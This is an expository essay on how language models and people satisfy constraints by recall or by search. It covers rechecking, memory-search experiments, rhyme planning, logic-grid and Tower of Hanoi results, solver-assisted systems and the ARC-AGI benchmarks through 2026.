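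Imperfect assessment can also lower accuracy. Suppose that rechecking fixes 20% of a model's wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. A model that is right half the time improves to 57.5%, while one that is right 90% of the time drops to 87.5%. If the rates stay the same, repeated rechecking moves both toward 80%. The more accurate a model already is, the more reliable its assessment has to be for rechecking to help.

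### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's worked solutions. Whenever a model was about to end its chain of thought, the software blocked the ending and inserted the word "Wait" to make it reconsider. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% as the average reached nearly 16,000. All three models showed the same rise and fall, on both school problems and competition mathematics.

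Rechecking probably got worse as the chains grew, because if it had fixed and spoiled answers at constant rates, accuracy would have leveled off after the peak instead of falling. Ghosal and colleagues found that the models' final answers became more varied as the chains got longer. They suggest that a little more variety helps a model abandon a wrong first answer, while a lot more scatters its answers away from the right one. On this view, even the early improvement comes from randomness rather than better reasoning, though their evidence is a simple mathematical model and a matching trend.

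This experiment is a harsh test. DeepSeek gave these small models no reinforcement learning, so they had learned to imitate the form of R1's self-correction without being rewarded for getting it right. The software also forced them to continue when they would have stopped. Making a model reconsider a finished answer can make it worse, but letting it finish is usually worthwhile. Accuracy went up when Dip and colleagues raised a token limit that had been cutting answers short.

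Beyond that point, extra tokens are better used on separate attempts. With 16,000 tokens, Ghosal and colleagues got up to 22% higher accuracy by dividing them among several independent chains and taking a vote than by extending a single chain.

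## Satisfying constraints by recall, in people and in language models

A chain of thought lets a model try an idea and drop it. The respondent in the 2024 exchange thought a model could often manage without one, because it could retrieve an answer that already met the conditions if it had learned to search its memory as people do. Psychologists have studied whether people can retrieve answers this way, mostly with word puzzles.

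### One word for three cues

In the Remote Associates Test, you see three words and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For *moon*, *dew* and *comb*, the answer is *honey* (honeymoon, honeydew, honeycomb). If people could search their memories with all three cues at once, the wrong words that came to mind would also be related to all three.

Smith, Huber and Vul (2013), in *Multiply-constrained semantic search in the Remote Associates Test*, gave 71 students 25 of these problems, with two minutes for each, and asked them to type every word they considered, right or wrong. Excluding 15 who typed very few words, the students solved 42% of the problems. The hardest problem was solved by 9% of them and the easiest by 86%.

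The researchers then measured how close the guesses were in meaning, using a statistical model trained on a large collection of texts. The guesses bunched around one cue at a time. Consecutive guesses had an average similarity of 0.25 when the same cue was nearest to both, and 0.14 otherwise. The other two cues had little if any effect on each guess.

Smith and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence *hair*, *brush*, *teeth*, *cheese*, *blue*, *dye*. *Comb* suggests the first three words and *moon* suggests *cheese*, which then leads to *blue*, and *blue* to *dye*. If *comb* later suggests *honey*, the person still has to check it against *moon* and *dew*, so the process is generate-and-test with memory as the generator.

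Memory could combine the cues in two simple ways, by averaging their percentages or by multiplying them. Suppose *comb* brings *hair* to mind 30% of the time and *honey* 5%, while *moon* and *dew* each bring *honey* to mind 5% of the time and *hair* 0.1%. If memory averages, *hair* comes up twice as often as *honey*. If it multiplies, a word has to fit all three cues, and *honey* comes up about 400 times as often as *hair*. The students' guesses look much more like averaging.

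Each guess also resembled the one before it, even when the student had moved to a different cue. On solved problems, the last ten guesses gradually became more similar to the right word, but on unsolved problems they became more similar to the final wrong guess at about the same rate. The students seem to have wandered through related words until they found the answer or ran out of time, rather than moving steadily toward it.

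Memory might work better with two cues. Smith and colleagues discuss an older experiment in which people given the cues "a mythical being" and "rhymes with ost" often said *ghost*, a word that either cue alone rarely or never produced. But that experiment recorded only final answers, so people may have thought of *most* and silently rejected it because it isn't a mythical being.

These results fit neither side of the 2024 exchange well. People mostly guess and check on this task, which counts against the commenter's picture of human reasoning. Three cues together also don't seem to bring up a word that fits them all, contrary to what the respondent's idea of semantic search would suggest. But people are very good at generating guesses. The students typed about eight words per problem, out of the tens of thousands they knew, and still solved nearly half of the problems. They may have considered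 other words without typing them, but probably not thousands.

### Memory search as foraging

In a related experiment with a single condition, described in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, Hills, Jones and Todd (2012) asked 141 students to name as many animals as they could in three minutes. The students named about 37 on average. People tend to name animals in groups, such as several pets and then several farm animals, and the researchers compared this to an animal eating the berries on one bush before moving to the next.

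Ecologists have a formula for when to move. If an animal finds g(t) berries during a time t on each bush, and spends a time T travelling between bushes, its average rate is

```
R = g(t) / (t + T)
```

Berries get harder to find as the animal empties a bush. To get the highest overall average rate, R, the animal should leave the bush when its current rate falls to R. By the same rule, a student who names an animal every five seconds on average should switch from pets to another category when the next pet takes more than about five seconds.

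The students roughly followed this rule. The first animal in a new group took longer than average and the second came quickly. The time between animals then grew until it approached the student's own average, when the student switched groups. For 132 of the 141 students, the wait for the last animal in a group did not differ detectably from their average. Students who departed further from the rule named about five fewer animals for each second of difference, though this is only a correlation.

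This pattern may not require a strategy. *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging* reports similar behaviour from a program that moved at random through a network of words linked by human associations. Clusters in the network would be enough to produce clusters in the answers, without any decision about when to leave a cluster.

Either explanation gives some support to the respondent's premise that LLMs have picked up semantic search from human text. Hills and colleagues represented memory with a simple model that learned which words occur together in 400 million words of Wikipedia. The model's map of animal names helped predict which animal a student would say next. Much of the layout of human memory can therefore be recovered from text, and LLMs learn from far more text. If people search their memories by something close to a random walk, LLMs may have little to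 copy beyond that layout.

### Settling many constraints together

People sometimes seem to weigh many conditions at once, as when they make sense of a story or form an impression of a stranger. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) gives an exact definition of what this might involve. A person accepts some elements of a set, such as a set of beliefs, and rejects the rest. Two elements that fit together have a positive constraint between them, which is satisfied if the person accepts both or rejects both. Two that conflict have a negative constraint, which is satisfied if the person accepts only one. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent choice is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

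Suppose you come home to find a cake missing and paw prints on the table. You have two competing hypotheses, that the dog ate the cake or that your flatmate did. The dog explains the missing cake and the paw prints, while the flatmate explains only the missing cake. These three explanatory links are positive constraints, and the competition between the hypotheses is a negative one. Accepting the dog, the prints and the missing cake, and rejecting the flatmate, satisfies three of the four constraints. If the weights are equal, no other choice that accepts the evidence satisfies more.

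With four elements there are only 16 ways to choose, but with 100 there are 2^100, or about 10^30. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no method to solve every large case exactly in a reasonable time. They propose an approximate method that uses a simple neural network. Each element becomes a unit. Units joined by a positive constraint excite each other, and units joined by a negative constraint suppress each other. All the units start with the same low activity and adjust together repeatedly until they stop changing. The method accepts the elements whose units end up active.

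Networks with hundreds of units settled in fewer than 200 rounds. One of them, given a description of *West Side Story* and 25 Shakespeare plays, picked out *Romeo and Juliet*. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best choice, or even to settle. But in the cases tried, it did as well as a slower method that guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible weight. Other researchers have found that the units' activity correlates strongly with people's confidence in an explanation.

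This is close to the process the commenter had in mind, and to the constraint satisfaction in Kralisch's design. It never goes through complete candidates one by one. It also allows some constraints to be broken, which is fine for working out who ate the cake but not for problems where every constraint must hold.

### How a language model combines conditions

An LLM uses several conditions at once differently. It processes text in a series of layers, each containing many attention heads. A head compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and copies information from those that seem relevant. Different heads can copy from different words, so by the time the model answers the *honey* problem, the last position can contain information from *moon*, *dew* and *comb*.

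The model's probability for each possible next token comes from a score. It is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that score:

```
probability of a token = e^score / sum of e^score over all tokens
```

Because of the exponential, adding to a score multiplies the probability. Suppose each of the three cues adds 3 to the score for *honey*, while *comb* adds 5 to the score for *hair* and the other cues add nothing. *Honey* scores 9 and *hair* scores 5, so *honey* is e^4, or about 55, times more likely, even though *hair* has the strongest link to any single cue. Smith and colleagues' students did not seem to multiply the effects of cues in this way. Real models also transform the information between layers, so their scores are rarely simple sums, but the example shows how one pass through the network can favour an answer that fits several conditions.

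However, one pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it has to write something. If the model can't interpret the second condition until it has worked out the first, or the third until it has worked out the second, a long enough chain of conditions will need more layers than the model has.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

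A line of rhyming verse has to satisfy two constraints, making sense and ending with the right sound. A model that writes one token at a time could improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, but by then there might be no rhyming word that makes sense. It could also pick the rhyme first and write towards it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret, so they trained a second network to imitate much of the model's processing. It used 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word *rabbit*. They could then trace which features contributed to a particular word in the model's output.

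Anthropic's researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The *rabbit* features also contributed to the model's choice of *like* in the middle of the line, which leads naturally to a comparison with an animal. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

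To check whether these features mattered, the researchers changed them and had the model write the line again. When they suppressed the feature for *rabbit*, the model wrote a line ending in *habit*. When they put in the feature for *green* from another poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in *green*, which no longer rhymed. They tried the change at each position in the text, and it had an effect only at the line break. They also inserted the feature for *rabbit* or *green* into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In one case, inserting *rabbit* produced a line about a timid hare.

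The main limitation is that Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they looked at. Either the model doesn't always plan or the second network missed some of the plans. The researchers also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Still, this is good evidence that an LLM can retrieve a word that fits two conditions, sound and meaning, and then build a sentence around it. The same two conditions produced *ghost* in the experiment with people. The model had at least two candidates available at once, as a chess network can, but this is far from searching through hundreds of possible lines.

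Other researchers have found mixed evidence of planning in smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if the model's representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write *an* to fit the coming word *accountant*. Of five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, only the largest reliably wrote *an* when it should have. The two smallest always wrote *a*. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

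Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights and found no sign of a plan at the line break. In the most direct test, he replaced all of a model's activity at the line break with the activity from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the model alone. Changing the activity just before the model wrote the rhyming word did affect the rhyme, as one would expect from improvisation.

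*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting that steering the internal activity of 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, at the line break, larger models have more information about the coming rhyme. Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement about the smallest models. All of these models are small by 2026 standards. Most of the evidence suggests that larger models plan more, so the best current models probably plan more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

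### Puzzles with nothing to recall

A poet who can't use *rabbit* can use *habit*, but a logic grid has only one right answer, and no single clue is enough to find it. The following example comes from *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), which generated 1,000 such puzzles to test LLMs.

Eric, Arnold and Peter live in a row of three houses. One drinks milk, one water and one tea. Their hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. The clues are:

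1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker, who has a neighbour on the left, can't be in the first house, and clue 6 rules out the second. Eric is therefore in the third house and the cook is in the second. Arnold can't be in the first house, so he is the cook and Peter lives in the first. Clue 3 then makes Eric the photographer and leaves Peter with gardening and tea.

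Constraint propagation solves this puzzle without guessing. But the fourth clue doesn't narrow down which house the cook lives in until you know where the milk drinker is. Recall doesn't help, because Arnold and cooking have no connection outside this puzzle. With N houses and M kinds of fact about each, there are (N!)^M possible arrangements, which is 216 for this puzzle and about 10^17 for six houses with six kinds of fact.

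The purest puzzles of this type are random satisfiability problems. Each has a number of variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to satisfy every clause. A clause with three variables rules out one in eight of the possible assignments, so n variables and m random clauses leave an average of

```
2^n × (7/8)^m
```

solutions. With 50 variables and 100 clauses, that is about 1.8 billion, and a solver can find one easily. With several hundred more clauses there is almost never a solution, and a solver soon runs into a contradiction whatever it tries. The hardest problems are in between, at about 4.27 clauses per variable. With 50 variables that means 214 clauses, which leave an average of about 440 solutions among 10^15 assignments, and many of these problems have none. A solver can go a long way down a wrong path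 before anything contradicts it.

The number of arrangements is therefore an incomplete measure of difficulty. Lin and colleagues also ran each logic grid through Z3, a standard solver, and counted its conflicts, the times it hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. Most of the models they tested struggled with puzzles that had more than about 10 million arrangements or caused more than 20 conflicts.

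The table gives the share of puzzles that the models solved, by the number of arrangements. The models date from 2024 and January 2025.

| Model | Under 10^3 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | Over 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o, at least one of 128 answers | 99.7% | 92.9% | 49.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
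| o1 (best of three runs) | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

The first two models wrote fairly short answers and failed on nearly all of the larger puzzles. The 405-billion-weight Llama did better than smaller versions on easy puzzles, but its size made almost no difference on hard ones. The reasoning models, R1 and OpenAI's o1, did far better, though their success rate also fell as the puzzles got harder.

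Writing out a search took far fewer tokens than guessing repeatedly. Over the whole test, o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 71.4% of the puzzles, using about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle. GPT-4o, given 128 attempts at each puzzle, got at least one right answer for 69.1% of them, but this took nearly 70,000 tokens per puzzle, and something still had to check the answers. Differences in the two models' training may account for part of the gap.

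The hidden reasoning of o1-preview also got longer as the search got harder. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, the points where Z3 had to backtrack, it wrote about 400 tokens per conflict. Past 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer, although the puzzles kept getting harder. It seems to have worked through the possibilities, up to a limit, rather than recalling the answer.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

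In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a similar result in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which received much more attention. They compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river.

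The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail at larger puzzle sizes than ordinary models do, but eventually run into the same fundamental limits.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs, thought this supported his decades-old argument that neural networks do well on problems like the ones they trained on but break down outside that range. He therefore doubted that LLMs would lead to AGI.

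*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objects to the tests instead. One objection is that the models were running out of space. Moving n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Even at five tokens per move, the solution for fifteen discs would be about 164,000 tokens long.

Small errors accumulating over many steps could also cause a collapse well before that point. A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects a mistake will solve the seven-disc puzzle 88% of the time, but the thirteen-disc puzzle only about 0.03%.

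Another objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river puzzle, each traveller has a guard and must not be near anyone else's guard unless their own is there. If the boat holds three people, five pairs can get across but six cannot. An automatic marker that isn't programmed to allow for this marks every answer wrong, including a correct statement that the puzzle is impossible.

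The comment also argues that the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. The Tower of Hanoi needs no search. You move the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc, and repeat. Getting three pairs across the river in a boat for two takes only 11 crossings, but several tempting moves lead to dead ends. Failing at the Tower of Hanoi therefore means making a mistake in a long procedure, and has little to do with satisfying constraints.

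Marcus granted that many people make mistakes with eight discs, but replied that AGI should be at least as reliable as an ordinary computer program. That is a reasonable demand on a finished system, though such a system could write the program and run it. A few lines of code solve the puzzle for any number of discs, and the comment recommends accepting other forms of answer to distinguish understanding a method from carrying it out.

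These objections weaken the Apple result a good deal, but they don't explain the decline on logic grids. Every logic grid in the test had exactly one solution, and the answer for six houses with six kinds of fact is a table of just 36 entries, though the working is long. Models that could write pages of correct prose failed to fill in that table because they searched too little first, or searched badly.

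### Handing the search to a solver

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the same logic grids that gives most of the searching to a conventional program. An LLM turns each clue into an instruction for a solver, which then looks for arrangements that obey all the instructions. If the solver finds none, the LLM must have made the clues too strict, and if it finds several, the LLM must have left something out. In both cases the system has the LLM try again. If the solver finds exactly one arrangement, the system accepts it.

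With Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion weights, this approach solved 97.9% of the 1,000 puzzles, including 96.5% of those with more than 10^10 arrangements. The best result without a solver on the test's public leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, by the reasoning model o3-mini. Because o3-mini dates from January 2025, its score is only weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do without tools.

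Skaisgiris and colleagues also made 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses, ten kinds of fact and about 10^46 arrangements. On these, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, solved 84.75% with the solver and none without it. Every attempt without the solver reached the 30,720-token limit before giving an answer, so these failures don't show that the model couldn't reason about the puzzles.

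Limits on length probably distorted some of their other comparisons too. On the original puzzles without a solver, a Qwen3 model that writes long chains of thought solved 35.5%, while a version that answers more directly solved 70.9%. The first model may have run out of tokens, because each answer was limited to 4,096, less than o1-preview used on average. This is a simpler explanation than the suggestion by Skaisgiris and colleagues that long reasoning may have confused it. With the solver, the long-reasoning model solved 39.4% of the original puzzles and 60.25% of the much larger ones. Confusion doesn't easily explain why it did better on harder puzzles, but the token limit could, because it had over seven times as many tokens for them.

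The solver never breaks a rule it is given, so the mistakes come from the LLM. It can run out of tokens, or it can misread a clue in a way that still leaves exactly one solution, which the system then accepts. How the system has the LLM state the clues also matters. *Logic.py* (2025), an earlier system tested on the original logic grids, has the LLM describe the whole puzzle in a special programming language before passing it to a solver. In Skaisgiris and colleagues' comparison using gpt-oss-20b, it solved 93.5% of those grids, against 84.7% for their system, but only 36.5% of the larger puzzles.

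### Menus and seating plans

Recall works well when each condition independently points towards the answer. For the host in the earlier example, *vegan*, *gluten-free* and *nut-free* each make some dishes more likely and others less likely, regardless of the other two. All three make dal more likely, and it is also easy to recall because plenty of people have cooked it for guests like these. An LLM may be better at this than a person, since it can weigh all three conditions in one pass, while a person tends to think of dishes that meet one condition and then check those against the other two.

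Seating the guests is a different kind of problem. Suppose eight people are eating at a round table. Two have just divorced, one is deaf in the left ear, and three will talk about work all evening if they sit together. The host can't use these facts to decide who gets a particular chair until someone else has been seated. There are 5,040 arrangements, and no past dinner to copy, because these eight people have never eaten together. Most hosts would write the names on scraps of paper and move them around. An LLM needs to do something similar in a chain of thought, or write a program that does it.

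The respondent was right that an LLM can often meet the conditions in a query by recall, but wrong if that was meant to cover every query. When the conditions interact and all of them have to hold, finding an answer takes search. The same is true for people, who can't recall the answer to a large logic grid either. The search need not be brute force. Drawing 128 separate answers from GPT-4o is close to what the commenter had in mind, but o1-preview solved slightly more of the puzzles with about a thirteenth of the tokens, by continuing from what it had already worked out.

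## Finding the constraints in unfamiliar problems

The clues in a logic grid puzzle give the solver every constraint. In other problems, the solver has to work out the constraints, and can miss one, like a host who forgets a guest's nut allergy, or obey one that doesn't exist.

Psychologists study the second mistake with insight problems, puzzles that leave people stuck until the answer suddenly comes to them. Günther Knoblich and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, used false sums made of matchsticks in Roman numerals. You have to move one match to make each sum true:

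```
VI = VII + I       becomes   VII = VI + I
III = III + III    becomes   III = III = III
```

People solved sums of the first kind far more often than sums of the second. To solve the second kind, you take the upright match from the plus sign and lay it flat to make another equals sign. In school arithmetic you change the numbers and leave the signs alone, and people follow that rule in the puzzle even though it doesn't apply there.

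The second sum has only thirteen matches, so a program could try every move in an instant. But if its programmer had assumed that a sum contains only one equals sign, that extra rule would exclude the right answer, and the program would finish its search without finding it. When Simonis instead left a rule out of his program for SEND + MORE = MONEY, it returned unwanted answers.

Dropping a false constraint isn't always enough to solve a problem. In the nine-dot problem, you join a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen, which is possible only if the lines run outside the square. Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba (1981) told people that they could go outside it, and most still failed. They now had more drawings to consider and still had to find the right one.

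### Chollet's definition

François Chollet built a test around finding the rule. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he turned his definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring new skills, into a formula. Simplified, each task contributes the following amount to a system's intelligence, and the total is an average over many tasks:

```
skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)
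```

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task is from anything in that practice. AlphaGo Zero became highly skilled, but only after 29 million games of practice at a single task, so it scores poorly.

Chollet's formula for intelligence leaves out computation, though he noted that it could be added. A system that learned a rule from three examples by checking a billion possibilities would therefore count as highly intelligent. ARC Prize's objection to brute force comes from the limits on computing that it later added to the test.

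The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair an input and its output, and one more input whose output you have to produce. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The puzzles require only basic prior knowledge, such as what an object is.

Here is an invented example. Every input has three horizontal bars on a black background, and every output keeps one of them.

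| | Top bar | Middle bar | Bottom bar | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, 4 cells | blue, 2 | green, 3 | red |
| Example 2 | yellow, 5 | red, 1 | blue, 3 | yellow |
| Example 3 | blue, 2 | red, 3 | green, 6 | green |
| Test | green, 2 | yellow, 6 | blue, 4 | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the red bar, the top bar or the longest bar. The second example rules out red and the third rules out the top, which leaves the longest bar, so the test answer is the yellow bar. But "keep every bar with at least four cells" also fits all three examples, and on the test it wrongly keeps the blue bar too. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) makes the same point about programs that solve ARC puzzles.

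People make this kind of mistake too. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) models people's answers as short programs and finds that people often settle on a rule simpler than the true one. In one puzzle, the right program chooses among eight ways of transforming a pattern, and a simpler program that always uses the same transformation reproduces a common wrong answer.

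### From enumeration to o3

The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of grid operations that a person had written in advance. The search could find a rule only if it could be built from those operations.

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replaced the list of operations with an LLM. He had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle and ran them on the examples. He then picked the twelve most promising, showed the model where each had gone wrong, and sampled about 3,000 attempted repairs. He chose the answers by a vote among the programs that fitted every example. The method solved 50% of a set of public puzzles, and 43% when ARC Prize checked it on puzzles it had kept back.

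The method finds the constraints by generate-and-test. GPT-4o proposes rules, and checking them against the examples eliminates most of them. Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs raised accuracy by about three percentage points. At that rate, going from 50% to 85% would have taken more than 25 million programs per puzzle. He also did much of the work himself, by writing worked examples for the prompt and finding better ways to present the grids.

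OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded six months later with far fewer attempts. When ARC Prize tested a preview of it in December 2024, it solved 75.7% of the held-back puzzles with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize initially estimated the cost at $20 to $30 per puzzle with six samples and about $4,500 with 1,024. Chollet estimated that a person would do a puzzle for about $5.

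OpenAI had trained the preview version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 was a different model and solved 53% at medium effort, so the preview's score depended heavily on the computing and preparation behind it.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. The rules behind its puzzles take more steps to work out than those in ARC-AGI-1, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The designers also removed or changed the kinds of puzzle that were easiest to brute-force, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). The released version of o3 solved less than 3% of the benchmark.

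They didn't remove all such puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that evolves short programs to explain the examples. It solves 13.33% of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle.

The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24%. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%, the score needed for its grand prize. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%.

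These entries ran offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that entry, several copies of an open-weight LLM each write programs and test them on the examples, and another step inspects and revises their answers. The basic idea is the same as Greenblatt's, but the whole run had four small GPUs for twelve hours, or about twelve GPU-minutes for each of the contest's 240 puzzles.

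### ARC-AGI-3

In a static puzzle, somebody has already chosen the examples that reveal the rule. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, instead consists of small video games with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a few keys or a pointer, and must find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

Scoring depends on how many actions the player takes to complete each level:

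```
level score = (human actions / AI actions)²
```

A system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating the human figure, and later levels count for more. ARC Prize designed this scoring to penalise brute force. It also had programs press keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure nobody could get past the introductory levels by luck.

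ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept the games that at least two of them finished, so its claim that humans can solve all of the games doesn't mean that most people can. The human action count is based only on people who completed the level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but switched to a more typical player's because the old standard rewarded luck, as it explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. This made high scores easier to get, but the effect was much smaller than the improvement in scores since March.

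No leading model reached 1% at launch. The table shows later results on the held-back games, with figures from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
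| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. OpenAI's also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses.

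The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the higher scores seem more relevant for judging whether an LLM can find constraints. A person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and letting a model do the same gives it no hints about the rules.

The records of play also look more like a system working out rules than one trying everything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using OpenAI's harness, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes, Astra used its own shorthand to record the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. ARC Prize found that once a system grasped how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won.

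In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. One game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra began with a pathfinding program, added the rules of combat when it met the guards, then modelled the patrols and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. It found the constraints by playing, and used ordinary search programs for much of the work of satisfying them. Frieder's contest system works similarly on a smaller scale. It tests a guess with a few moves and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules.

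Constraints are still easier to find in these games than in many real problems. ARC Prize notes that the games' rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. A player can also safely test whether a wall is solid by walking into it, but a host who tests for a nut allergy by serving the cake could harm a guest.

### Search or reasoning, according to Chollet

In mid-2024 Chollet held that LLMs could not reason about new problems at all. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* summarised his view as being that they only seem to reason because they can match patterns against the many problems they have seen. The post gave a 10% chance that LLMs alone would reach 85% on ARC before hybrids like Greenblatt's did. Whether o3's result contradicts this depends on whether an LLM sampled 1,024 times still counts as an LLM alone.

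Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks. He suggested that it searched through possible chains of thought, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches through moves, with each chain acting as a program written in ordinary language. This was a guess, and OpenAI's researchers described the model more simply, as an LLM with more reinforcement learning. But he no longer treated search as a reason to deny that a system was intelligent. He had long thought that AI would need search over programs, guided by a neural network.

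In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) named the refinement loop as the main theme of the 2025 contest. In a refinement loop, a system repeatedly improves its solution to one task. ARC Prize (2025) even wrote that "refinement is intelligence".

By the spring of 2026 the objection had become that reasoning models depend too much on knowledge. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize says these models have some ability to handle new problems, but only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where answers can be checked exactly during training. It argues that human reasoning has no such limit. This overstates the contrast, since a chess master's judgement also relies on tens of thousands of remembered patterns. And in September 2026 Astra did well on games that ARC Prize had designed to need almost no prior knowledge. Chollet declined to call Astra AGI, but according to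 Beam AI, a software company, he saw new behaviour in its reasoning, which he described as efficient symbolic modelling of unfamiliar environments.

### What else ARC might measure

One objection is that ARC tests vision. People see a grid as shapes, while an LLM often gets it as rows of numbers. Greenblatt thought that poor vision was a major reason for GPT-4o's failures. If so, early scores understated its reasoning. The objection is weaker for later models. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built using some of the public games, so the model could evidently read the screen. But it still scored 0% in another game with the same harness, so the harness had partly supplied the researchers' own knowledge of what to look for.

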